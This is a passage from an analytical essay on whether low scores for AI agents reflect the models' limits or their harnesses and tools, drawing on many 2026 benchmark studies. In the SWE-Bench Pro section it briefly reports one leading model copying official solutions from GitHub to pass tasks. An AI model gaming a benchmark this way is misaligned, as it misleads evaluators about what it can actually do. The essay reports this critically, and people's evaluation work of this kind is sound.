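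Inter-scaffold reliability can show that a comparison between two models is fair, but it can't show whether a low score reflects the models' limits. A harness that cut every model's score in half would leave the ranking unchanged, and reliability could still be close to 1. Even then, a score of 2.5% could be far below what either model could achieve.

### Can transcripts settle the question?

Experiments like these are expensive, so many researchers read the transcript instead. A transcript records each message, command and result in a run, so it contains far more evidence of causes than the finished files that RLI's judges saw. The researchers look for the step where the run went wrong and decide what caused the failure.

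Experts often disagree about which step that is. Three specialists, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs by teams of agents for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The researchers argue that more than one of these answers can be right. For example, an expert who thinks the agent should have searched the web first will see a mistake where another sees a reasonable attempt to write code.

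Annotators seem to agree more when asked for one decisive step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators named the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 is good and anything below about 0.67 is too low even for tentative conclusions. The annotators later settled every case by discussion.

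Discussion also raised agreement in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), where two people classified the causes of language models' errors. Their agreement was 71.4% on an initial 21 cases and 88.2% after they discussed their definitions. Such agreement shows that people can learn to apply the same rules, but following those rules may still lead them to blame the wrong cause.

AI judges do no better at identifying which step caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each try this on 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 51% of the runs, only two agreed on 23%, and the other 26% went to manual review.

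None of these studies examined whether the model or the setup was to blame. That question has fewer possible answers, so agreement might be higher. But a more basic weakness of reading transcripts is that the candidates for blame are usually steps the agent took. Suppose an agent never tries to open Blender because nothing in its environment indicates that a 3D program is available. The transcript will contain a bad decision to draw the earbuds with a plotting library, and a reader will probably blame the model for it.

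*DeFA* (2026) uses an AI judge to assess whether a correct action was possible at the step suspected of causing the failure, and whether taking it would have led to success. The first question could identify cases where the model failed because it lacked the necessary software. However, the judge answers both questions by reading, and nobody reruns the task with the step corrected to check.

The categories researchers choose can also determine whether a failure is attributed to the model or the setup. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sorts agents' failures on a test and attributes most of them to the model. The largest group, 47%, consists of wrong strategies (30%) and giving up too early (17%). But the count excludes runs that hit a time or resource limit, on the grounds that those reflect the environment, so it can't show how failures as a whole divide between the model and the setup. Some of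 the agents that gave up early might have continued in a harness that required another check before stopping. The paper also reports runs that varied the model and the harness, which provide stronger evidence than the labels.

*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) classifies failures by the ability the model lacked, such as knowledge of the subject or the use of information from much earlier in a long run, and matches each type to a change in the harness that could fix it. For example, a harness can supply missing facts or repeat an old instruction. If that fixes the failure, it wasn't a model limit as defined here, even if a label such as "lack of knowledge" described it accurately.

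An obvious symptom in the transcripts may not be the cause either. Zhang and colleagues found an example in Kimi's poor results on ClawMark. In the two harnesses where Kimi did badly, Codex CLI and Pi CLI, it sometimes reasoned about what to do next and then produced neither an action nor an answer. This never happened in the two harnesses where it did well. But it affected 6.75% of the runs in Codex CLI and 40.5% in Pi CLI, and within each harness the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so whatever held Kimi back was also present in the runs without the symptom.

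Repeating a task many times can make transcripts much more informative. In the trade-records test, GPT-4o sometimes did perfectly and sometimes failed completely, so Zhang and colleagues ran one such task 30 times to find out why. GPT-4o tended to get the page numbering wrong and request page 0 from the service. It eventually tried a different page number in all 14 successful runs but in none of the 16 failed ones.

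Even a cause this clear doesn't settle whether GPT-4o had reached its limit. A better model would have tried another number, but a harness that returned the message "page numbers start at 1" might have let GPT-4o recover too. Running GPT-4o again with that message added would show whether it does.

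## How much do scores change when only the harness changes?

Researchers have run many models in more than one harness, and the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses ranges from zero to 58 percentage points (Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark). On professional tasks, a model's scores in established harnesses usually differ by about 5 to 13 points. That is often more than the gap between leading models, but far less than the nearly 39-point rise in RLI's top score.

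### Large gaps on coding and customer service

One widely cited example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents fix bugs and add features in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in the test's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that researchers should disclose their harnesses, take both figures from a leaderboard kept by Morph, a company that makes tools for coding agents. The 9.5-point difference is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard harness.

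Claude Code differs from the standard harness in many ways, so the extra 9.5 points can't be attributed to any one feature. The test also had serious faults. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed its 731 public tasks and repaired or dropped 480 of them. They found that one leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those 351. A harness with better web access could raise a model's score this way, although there is no evidence that this happened with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

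The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs the same models in several harnesses, found even larger gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task coding test. One harness, SWE-agent, is built for repairing code, and the other is meant for many kinds of test. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the general-purpose harness. Sonnet 4.5 led GPT-5 by 22 points in both, so the general-purpose harness greatly lowered both models' scores without changing which ranked higher.

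The harness's effect on scores matters for RLI because the first agents tested on it had no specialist harness for most of their work. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made videos and floor plans in OpenHands, a harness built for programming.

The evidence from τ-bench is weaker. In this test, an agent serves customers under a written policy and must leave the company's database in the right state. Zhang and colleagues, the team behind the trade-records test, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on 15 retail tasks in each of the four harnesses that come with τ-bench. The harnesses differ mainly in how they prompt the model, for example whether it must write out its reasoning before each action. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale, or four of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one harness and came last in another. But each agent attempted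 each task only once, and the researchers found that chance differences between attempts were about as large as the gap between harnesses.

### Does the model or the harness matter more?

Arguing for disclosure, Zhang and colleagues claim that on long tasks, the harness often affects scores as much as the choice between models of similar ability, or more. Their experiment on 100 programming tasks supports this. Moving from their simplest harness to their fullest raised scores from 52.5% to 65.5% for GLM-5.1, from 55.0% to 63.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 52.0% to 60.5% for Kimi K2.6. With the same harness, the three models scored within five points of each other. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

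*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found almost the opposite. It tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest. Nearly every pairing was run at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each, for 53,100 runs in total. Differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between harnesses for only 0.36%. Interactions and chance accounted for the remaining 4%. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the harness with the highest average score, but it beat the fourth-placed harness by only 0.2 points.

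Both results can be right, because the share of variance attributed to models or harnesses depends on which ones a study includes. Zhang and colleagues chose three models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard and deliberately stripped down one of their harnesses. Koc and colleagues chose models with average scores from 18.8% to 62.5% and harnesses that people already use. When Koc and colleagues kept only the five best models, the models' share of the variance fell to 65.6% and the harnesses' share rose to 16.5%.

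Percentage points are easier to compare. These are the pass rates of the five best models:

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% | 9.6 |
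| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% | 17.9 |

The top three models averaged within 1.1 points of each other, and the choice of harness mattered more than the choice among these models. Within a single harness, the three models differed by a median of 4.3 points, while the same model's scores differed by a median of 9.9 points between harnesses. The harness hardly mattered to a choice between GPT-6 Astra and the small GPT-6 Luna, which averaged 18.8%.

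Much of the effect comes from a few bad matches between model and harness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored at least seven points lower in Claude Code than in any other harness. Without Claude Code, the gaps between their best and worst harnesses shrink to 2.9 and 2.1 points. A developer's own harness wasn't always best for its model, since Fable 5.2 scored higher in Hermes than in Anthropic's Claude Code.

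### Professional tasks

*Agents' Last Exam*, a test led by the University of California, Berkeley, is more like RLI. Its tasks are based on projects that professionals had already completed, in fields including 3D modelling, video and engineering design as well as finance and medicine. Each agent has up to five hours on a virtual machine with the relevant professional software installed. Scripts grade most of the results. In the main comparisons, the researchers added the same 14 screenshot, mouse and keyboard tools to every harness.

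In June 2026, *Agents' Last Exam* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the public tasks in Codex, 23.0% in ALE-Claw, 21.1% in OpenClaw, 20.7% in Cursor and 19.1% in Droid. ALE-Claw is the researchers' simplified version of OpenClaw. The gap between GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses was only about seven of the 152 public tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied somewhat more, from 13.2% in Claude Code to 20.4% in Cursor.

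The researchers compared these gaps of 4.9 and 7.2 points with the 16.8 points between the best and worst models in OpenClaw, and concluded that model choice matters roughly three times as much as harness choice. This probably overstates the difference, because they compared at least 12 models but no more than five harnesses, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as more items are compared. The comparison also omits GPT-5.4, which passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw but only 7.2% in Codex, a gap of 13.3 points that is nearly as large as the one between the best and worst models. GPT-5.4 also earned less partial credit in Codex. On the easiest group of tasks, its average score was 57.8 out of 100 in OpenClaw and 22.8 in Codex.

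Another comparison includes OpenHands, one of RLI's original harnesses. On the 105 tasks that run on Linux, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 16.7% in Claude Code, 13.3% in ForgeCode, 13.2% in Hermes, 11.9% in Terminus and 9.0% in OpenHands. Part of the difference may come from tool access, since some of these harnesses worked only through the command line. Still, the results support the complaint that OpenHands held back RLI's first agents. But even a harness that doubled Grok 4's RLI score would have raised it only from 2.1% to 4.2%.

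Scores on a revised set of 122 tasks are now much higher. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 45.9% in ALE-Claw. Kimi K3.1 Pro in Kimi Code and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code follow with 43.4% each, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex has 42.6%. Many models ran only in their developer's own harness, so the leaderboard compares complete agents. The one model listed in two harnesses, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, passed 29.5% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code.

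### What the harness changes

Most of these experiments swap one whole harness for another, which measures the size of the effect but doesn't identify its cause. Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses and listed every difference between them, but they too changed several features at once. The middle harness kept less history in context, described tools more briefly and retried failed requests, and it raised scores by 3.5 to 7 points. The fullest harness added checks and ways to recover from mistakes, and it raised scores by another 1.5 to 9 points.

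The simplest harness showed the model every earlier step, up to 200,000 tokens. The middle one kept about 32,000 tokens, summarised older steps, and brought back the five that seemed most relevant. With the middle one, all three models did better and total token use fell by 36%. In the simplest harness, a model often found a plausible repair, then lost track of something important in the long history or used up its 50 steps.

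The comparison between OpenClaw and ALE-Claw comes closer to isolating the effect of context. ALE-Claw keeps a similar main working loop but removes features such as scheduled prompts and messaging, which cuts the standing instructions by about 65%. Opus 4.7 improved from 15.1% to 18.4% and GPT-5.5 from 21.1% to 23.0%, but GPT-5.4 fell from 20.5% to 11.8%, so a simpler harness can help one model and hurt another. ALE-Claw also has different tools for controlling the desktop, so the shorter instructions may not be the cause.

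**Tool descriptions.** Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, trace the interest in harness design to SWE-agent, whose developers substantially raised a model's coding scores by redesigning the commands it used to view and edit files. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the simplest harness gave long descriptions of every tool and passed on raw error messages. The middle one briefly described only the relevant tools and put errors into a standard form. Models made fewer malformed requests with the middle harness, though the researchers can't separate the effect of these changes from that of the shorter context.

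Poorly matched tools might also explain why OpenAI's models did badly in Claude Code on ShellBench. The three OpenAI models made 144% to 184% more tool calls there than their average across the harnesses. They may have struggled with unfamiliar tools, or Claude Code's instructions may have led them to do unnecessary work.

**Time limits.** The coding harness mini-swe-agent stops any command after 30 seconds. Dan and colleagues compared it with Pi and OpenCode, which have no such limit. Mini-swe-agent scored within two points of the best harness with all three models, and it beat Pi with two of them. Agents got round the limit by running long jobs in the background and waiting for them to finish. But the harnesses also had different tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. An agent could also render an earbud animation in the background, if the model used this workaround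 and the harness didn't end the session before the render finished.

Time limits on whole runs had little effect in these tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 of Dan and colleagues' 642 tasks, but 65 of those runs passed because the graders accepted the work the agent had finished by then. On Agents' Last Exam, 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. These results don't show that RLI's one-hour sessions were long enough for animation.

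**Retries.** The trade-records test provides the clearest evidence on retries, because some of its tasks contain only one kind of fault. In two of these tasks, the service rejects a request with a temporary error. When Zhang and colleagues removed the automatic retries, GPT-4o and four stronger models still completed both tasks in every run, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 19 of 20. Automatic retries therefore made almost no difference to models that could recognise a temporary error. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored zero, but they submitted no usable records, so their scores are weak evidence about retries.

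In the coding experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the middle harness sometimes accepted a repair that fixed one bug and caused another. The fullest harness also checked each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. These additions raised GLM-5.1's score by nine points, GPT-5.4's by five and Kimi K2.6's by 1.5.

Dan and colleagues found that agents which tested their code after the last edit had about twice the odds of success, after adjusting for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. This is only a correlation, since an agent close to a solution may be more likely to run a final test. Failed runs in their test typically contained 1.6 to 2 times as much model output as successful ones. Agents mostly failed after working for too long, so a rule against stopping early would not have helped much. Such a rule could help on Agents' Last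 Exam, where giving up early accounted for 17% of the classified failures.

**Reporting.** Sometimes two agents do equally good work but score differently because only one presents it as the client asked. In ShellBench's restaurant task, the user asked the agent to choose a restaurant and name the files behind its decision. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times, mostly because they left out a source. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored the whole test without the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. On RLI, where one missing file can fail a project, a harness could raise the score just by prompting the model to check the list of deliverables.

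A comparison of harnesses also has to keep the model's reasoning effort fixed. Claude Sonnet 5.5's ShellBench score rose from 29.8% at its lowest effort to 48.9% at its highest, a much larger change than any harness produced for that model. Two products with different default effort settings could therefore score differently even if their harnesses were equally good.

### Do harnesses matter less as models improve?

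There is good reason to expect this. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors, tasks that earlier harnesses had to manage for them. If a model does these things well by itself, a harness that does them adds little.

In the trade-records test, all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested got perfect results on a task with duplicate records when the harness handled retries, duplicates and submission. When the models had to do this themselves, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 still got perfect results, but GPT-4o's average fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B fell to zero. There were only five runs per model in each condition.

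Two successive OpenAI models show a similar pattern on professional tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% | 16.8 |
| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% | 11.2 |
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% | 0.6 |
| Gap between best and worst | 13.3 | 2.9 | |

The gap between the same three harnesses fell from 13.3 points with GPT-5.4 to 2.9 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored much higher in the two harnesses where GPT-5.4 had struggled but almost the same in OpenClaw, so testing only in OpenClaw would have shown little improvement. One pair of models can't establish a trend, though, and GPT-5.4 may have been an unusually poor match for Codex.

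SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired coding test from October 2026, is harder to interpret because most scores are close to 100%. Its 51 "hard" tasks are ones that at least two of five model families had failed.

| Model | Harness | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
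| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-swe-agent | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | mini-swe-agent | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Dan and colleagues ran three of these models, all with downloadable weights, in two more harnesses:

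| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Gap, all tasks | Gap, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 21.6 |

They concluded that the harness affected cost more than it affected accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. Cost also varied more than accuracy in ShellBench, where an average run cost $0.29 in Pi and $0.53 in OpenClaw, but average pass rates were practically the same.

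Inkling, the weakest of the three models, was also the most sensitive to the harness, which fits the idea that better models need less help. A ceiling effect could also explain this, because a model that solves 97% of the tasks in one harness can gain at most three points in another, so gaps between high scores must be small. Counting failures instead of successes makes the differences look larger. Kimi K3 failed about 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode, so switching from Pi to OpenCode would have prevented roughly four in ten of its failures. Kimi K3's gap also grows from 1.7 points to 7.8 on the hard tasks, which leave more room for differences.

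The same problem arises at the bottom of the scale. When almost every project fails, as in RLI's first round, two harnesses' scores can't differ by more than a few points. RLI's current top score of 41.3% is near the middle of the scale, so the choice of harness could now change the score much more than in 2025.

ShellBench scores aren't bunched near the maximum, and they don't show harnesses mattering less for stronger models. The median gap between harnesses was 9.9 points for the five strongest models and 5.6 for the other six that ran in all five harnesses. As a share of each model's average score, however, the median gap was about 16% for the stronger group and 20% for the others. The gap stayed between four and six points across Anthropic's models, and was larger for OpenAI's two stronger models than for GPT-6 Luna.

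ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, provides a more striking counterexample. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Even one of the strongest public models therefore gained nearly 30 points from a better setup, and the benefit could be larger because 100% is the maximum score. However, the result may not carry over to paid projects, and the two scores don't show which part of the adaptation helped.

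These results make more sense if we separate harness features that make up for a model's weaknesses from those that determine what it can see and do. Automatic retries make up for a weakness, and better models stop needing them. An output limit restricts what any model can do. One task in the trade-records test requires the model to write out 750 records in a single submission, which is more than the harness allows, so even a perfect model would score at most 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1. Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.04. Similarly, even a better model couldn't inspect an animation if the harness never returned an image.

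### From code to design, video and CAD

Coding benchmarks probably understate how much the harness matters for visual work. Every harness can pass the text output of a program's tests to the model, but the model can check an animation only if the harness returns images.

Agents' Last Exam includes visual work, but its results don't give the gap between harnesses for each field. Every harness in the main comparisons also had the same screenshot and mouse tools, which removed some of the differences that would matter most. Agents rarely used these tools and mostly typed commands instead, even though about a third of the public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool. Differences in how the harnesses handled images and clicks therefore had little chance to affect the scores.

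The earlier finding by Hardy and colleagues is consistent with this. Model rankings changed most between harnesses on live websites and least on work that mainly involved running code. Task length probably matters too. The median ShellBench run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness, so an agent had little time to lose track of its instructions. The tiny average differences between harnesses on ShellBench are therefore a poor guide to how much a harness could help with a long animation project.

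### The case for disclosing harnesses

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes the setup under seven headings:

| Heading | What researchers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | The machine, network access, and limits on time and steps |
| Tools | Which tools the model has, how the harness describes them, and how it reports errors |
| Context | How much history the model sees and how the harness shortens it |
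| Scheduling | When the agent retries, delegates or stops |
| Observability | What the harness records, so that others can examine failures |
| Verification | How the harness checks the work |
| Governance | What the agent may do and when a person must approve |

A card would have resolved several questions about RLI's first results, such as whether the one-hour limit applied outside the desktop. It would also be more informative than a product name. Koc and colleagues give the exact version of each harness they tested, whereas a leaderboard entry such as "Codex GPT 5.5" doesn't include the harness version.

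Some researchers want everyone to use one standard harness. That makes comparisons fairer, but the choice of harness can decide the result. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 0.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 with OpenClaw and 16.8 points higher with Codex. Zhang and colleagues accept a standard harness as long as researchers describe it, but they prefer testing models in several.

A forecaster needs to know whether an agent failed because of its model or its harness. A company can replace a poor harness in weeks, but a failure that comes from the model may last until someone trains a better one. Some people object that separating the two is artificial because customers buy a complete agent, which is a fair point about buying decisions but not about forecasts.

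Disclosure alone won't provide that explanation, because if two cards differ under all seven headings, a reader still won't know which difference mattered. The cards would mainly help other researchers repeat a run with one feature changed, an experiment most of these comparisons lack.

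## How much do agents gain when only their tools change?

A few experiments change the agent's tools and hold most other things fixed. Giving a computer-use agent ready-made functions in addition to its mouse and keyboard has raised scores by about 1 to 14 percentage points. The gain can exceed 20 points when the agent previously had no way to carry out a necessary step.

Tool access and harness design overlap, because the harness passes the model's calls to each program. Guo and colleagues count the action interface, which determines what the model can do, as one of six parts of the harness. One practical way to separate the two is to ask what needs fixing. The problem is tool access if someone has to install Blender, and harness design if Blender is installed but someone has to rewrite the harness so that it returns the rendered image.

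### Ready-made functions beside the mouse

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) builds on OSWorld, a widely used test of everyday desktop tasks such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. It adds 158 functions for seven programs, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside software. For example, installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps with the mouse but only one with a function. The agent can choose either method at every step.

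Reviewers marked 250 of the 361 tasks as ones where at least one function would save effort. These are the scores with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs:

| Agent | Mouse and keyboard only | With functions | Gain | Gain where a function helps | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 | 18.2 | −0.6 |
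| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 | −0.6 | 3.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gained the most, mainly on the tasks where a function should help. They also had the lowest scores without functions, probably because they were bad at working the screen. The results for Agent-S2.5, which pairs o3 with a second model that locates buttons, support this explanation. It scored 47.1% without functions, compared with 12.8% for o3 alone, and adding the functions raised its score by only 2.4 points. So the functions seem to have made up for a weakness in o3 that a second model could also fix.

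Qwen3-VL gained slightly more on the tasks where no function was supposed to help, so its 5.3-point gain may have little to do with useful tools. The test may also slightly overstate how much the functions help. Jia and colleagues produced 72 of the candidate functions by having o3 write code that solved OSWorld's own tasks, although reviewers later removed functions that suited only one task.

### When a necessary command is missing

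Those agents could always fall back on the mouse. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that fallback by having GPT-5.5 attempt 440 desktop tasks using only commands written for each program. The commands came from *CLI-Anything* (2026), a system that builds command-line tools for desktop software. The instructions forbade the agent to bypass the commands by writing its own code or editing the files directly.

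By the researchers' count, the original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the grading scripts checked. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 fill in the missing commands, and its score with the new set rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. Some of the task types resemble RLI's:

| Tasks | Original commands | Repaired commands | Mouse and keyboard (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 42.9% | 81.6% | 73.5% |
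| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 86.8% | 60.5% |
| Visual design | 54.9% | 66.7% | 47.1% |
| CAD and 3D | 67.3% | 73.5% | 46.9% |
| All 440 tasks | 48.2% | 69.3% | 59.1% |

The repair used the grading scripts as a guide, so 69.3% is closer to an upper bound than to what a company would get from installing the commands. Still, someone who saw only the 48.2% pass rate might have blamed GPT-5.5 for failures that the tools caused. The 30.7% of tasks it still failed are more likely to reflect a limit of the model, because the repaired commands could satisfy every check.

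How easily an agent can use an installed program can depend on the program's release. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) compared releases of six free programs on 255 tasks, keeping the agent and the tasks the same. Agents controlled the programs through code. They did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all 12 pairings of a model and a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved most in QGIS, a mapping program, where its pass rate rose from 33% to 65%. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

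One QGIS task was to make a map that groups countries by GDP in equal steps. In the old release, the agent had to build eleven groups by hand, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation for this grouping, and the same agent finished in 11 turns.

Web access could matter a great deal too, but none of these experiments compared agents with and without it. Brand and Burnham note that over half of GDPval's tasks involve research and depend on the live web, so an agent without web access would presumably do much worse on the benchmark. RLI's organisers allow browsing but block pages known to contain the finished work. The closest test is the coding experiment in which Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, but it mainly measured how often a model had relied on copying the answer.

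### Graphical control or code?

GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of Zhou and colleagues' tasks when it used a mouse and keyboard, but only 24.3% when it used the original commands. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *EngiWorld*. They tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering and design software, and every model scored higher on the command-line tasks than on the graphical ones.

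The results differ partly because the studies used "command line" to mean different things. Zhou and colleagues allowed only a fixed list of commands, which had many gaps, whereas the EngiWorld agents could write their own scripts. Wu and colleagues compared these two options on 368 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 68.5% of them when it wrote code for each program's own programming interface, and 17.4% when it used commands from CLI-Anything. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures with CLI-Anything, and an agent that can write code can often build the missing operation itself.

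EngiWorld used different tasks for the command line and the graphical interface, so the gap in scores between them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the interface. Comparing models on the same tasks is more informative. On the command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored between 47.9 and 48.6 out of 100. On the graphical tasks, Opus 5 scored 40.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 28.6 and DeepSeek 2.0. All three had the same programs and controls, so tool access can't explain that spread. It must come from the models' skill at using graphical interfaces or from a harness that suited some of them better.

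In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) argue that agents' skill with graphical interfaces is catching up with their skill with text commands. They ran Gemini Flash models on four kinds of task, such as finding a place in a 3D scene or marking objects in a video, and offered the same operations through either a graphical interface or text commands. The two scores were within four points of each other on every task, and the graphical interface scored higher on two. However, the researchers built these programs for the agent, and software like Photoshop has far more menus and dialogs to get lost in.

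Other work suggests that agents do best when they can both write code and control the screen. *CoAct-1* (2025) paired a programming agent with one that operated the screen, and the pair needed about 10 steps per OSWorld task, compared with 15 for an earlier screen-based agent. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) tried the same design on long office tasks and concluded that graphical control alone was often not enough.

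How much agents gain from having both graphical control and a command line depends heavily on how researchers choose the tasks. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selected 114 tasks that require both, such as spotting a fault on a visual dashboard and then editing a server's settings. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 1.8% of them with graphical control only, 3.5% with the command line only and 35.1% with both. On *MCPWorld* (2025), where agents can do most tasks either way, the corresponding scores were 70.7%, 53.2% and 75.1%.

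The gain of more than 31 points on WeaveBench therefore confirms that the researchers found the kind of task they were looking for, but it can't predict the gain on ordinary work. Another cause of the low graphical-only score is that screenshots filled the model's context window before the tasks ended, as Li and colleagues report. A harness that discarded old screenshots might have prevented this.

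### Having a tool and using it well

A tool helps only if the agent notices it, picks it at the right moment, gives it correct instructions and understands the result. Jia and colleagues tried to measure part of this with a "tool invocation rate":

tool invocation rate = (tasks solved with a function where one helps + tasks solved without a function where none helps) ÷ all tasks

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate of any single model, 36.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that models underuse their tools. But the formula counts only solved tasks, so the rate can't exceed the model's overall score, which was 43.3%. On the tasks where a function helps, Claude solved 42.4% in total and 35.3% with a function, so it used a function in about 83% of the tasks it solved. The same calculation gives 86% for o3 and 63% for Seed1.5-VL. These models used the functions fairly often when they succeeded,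 but the published rates don't show how often they ignored a useful function when they failed.

Simple counts of tool calls can also mislead because an agent can leave a tool unused when it has found another way to do the same thing. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 had a screenshot tool but took screenshots through the command line 2.2 times as often as it used that tool. Graphical work made up 33.9% of its calls when they were classified by tool name, but 62.9% when Li and colleagues looked at what the commands did.

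Sometimes the unused tool would have helped, though. Li and colleagues read 39 runs closely and attributed about a quarter of the failures to poor planning or tool choice. Some of these agents kept writing scripts, which seemed easier to control, instead of using the graphical tools.

An agent can also use a tool and get nothing from it. Gao and colleagues switched a tool for viewing images on and off for command-line agents, which could use it to look at renderings of their own work. If a task came with a drawing, the agent could see that drawing either way. These are the scores out of 100:

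| Model | Drawing supplied, tool off | Drawing supplied, tool on | Change | No drawing, tool off | No drawing, tool on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7 | 68.3 | +1.6 | 48.1 | 41.5 | −6.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36.7 | 40.0 | +3.3 | 33.3 | 36.6 | +3.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 41.7 | 36.7 | −5.0 | 31.5 | 26.5 | −5.0 |

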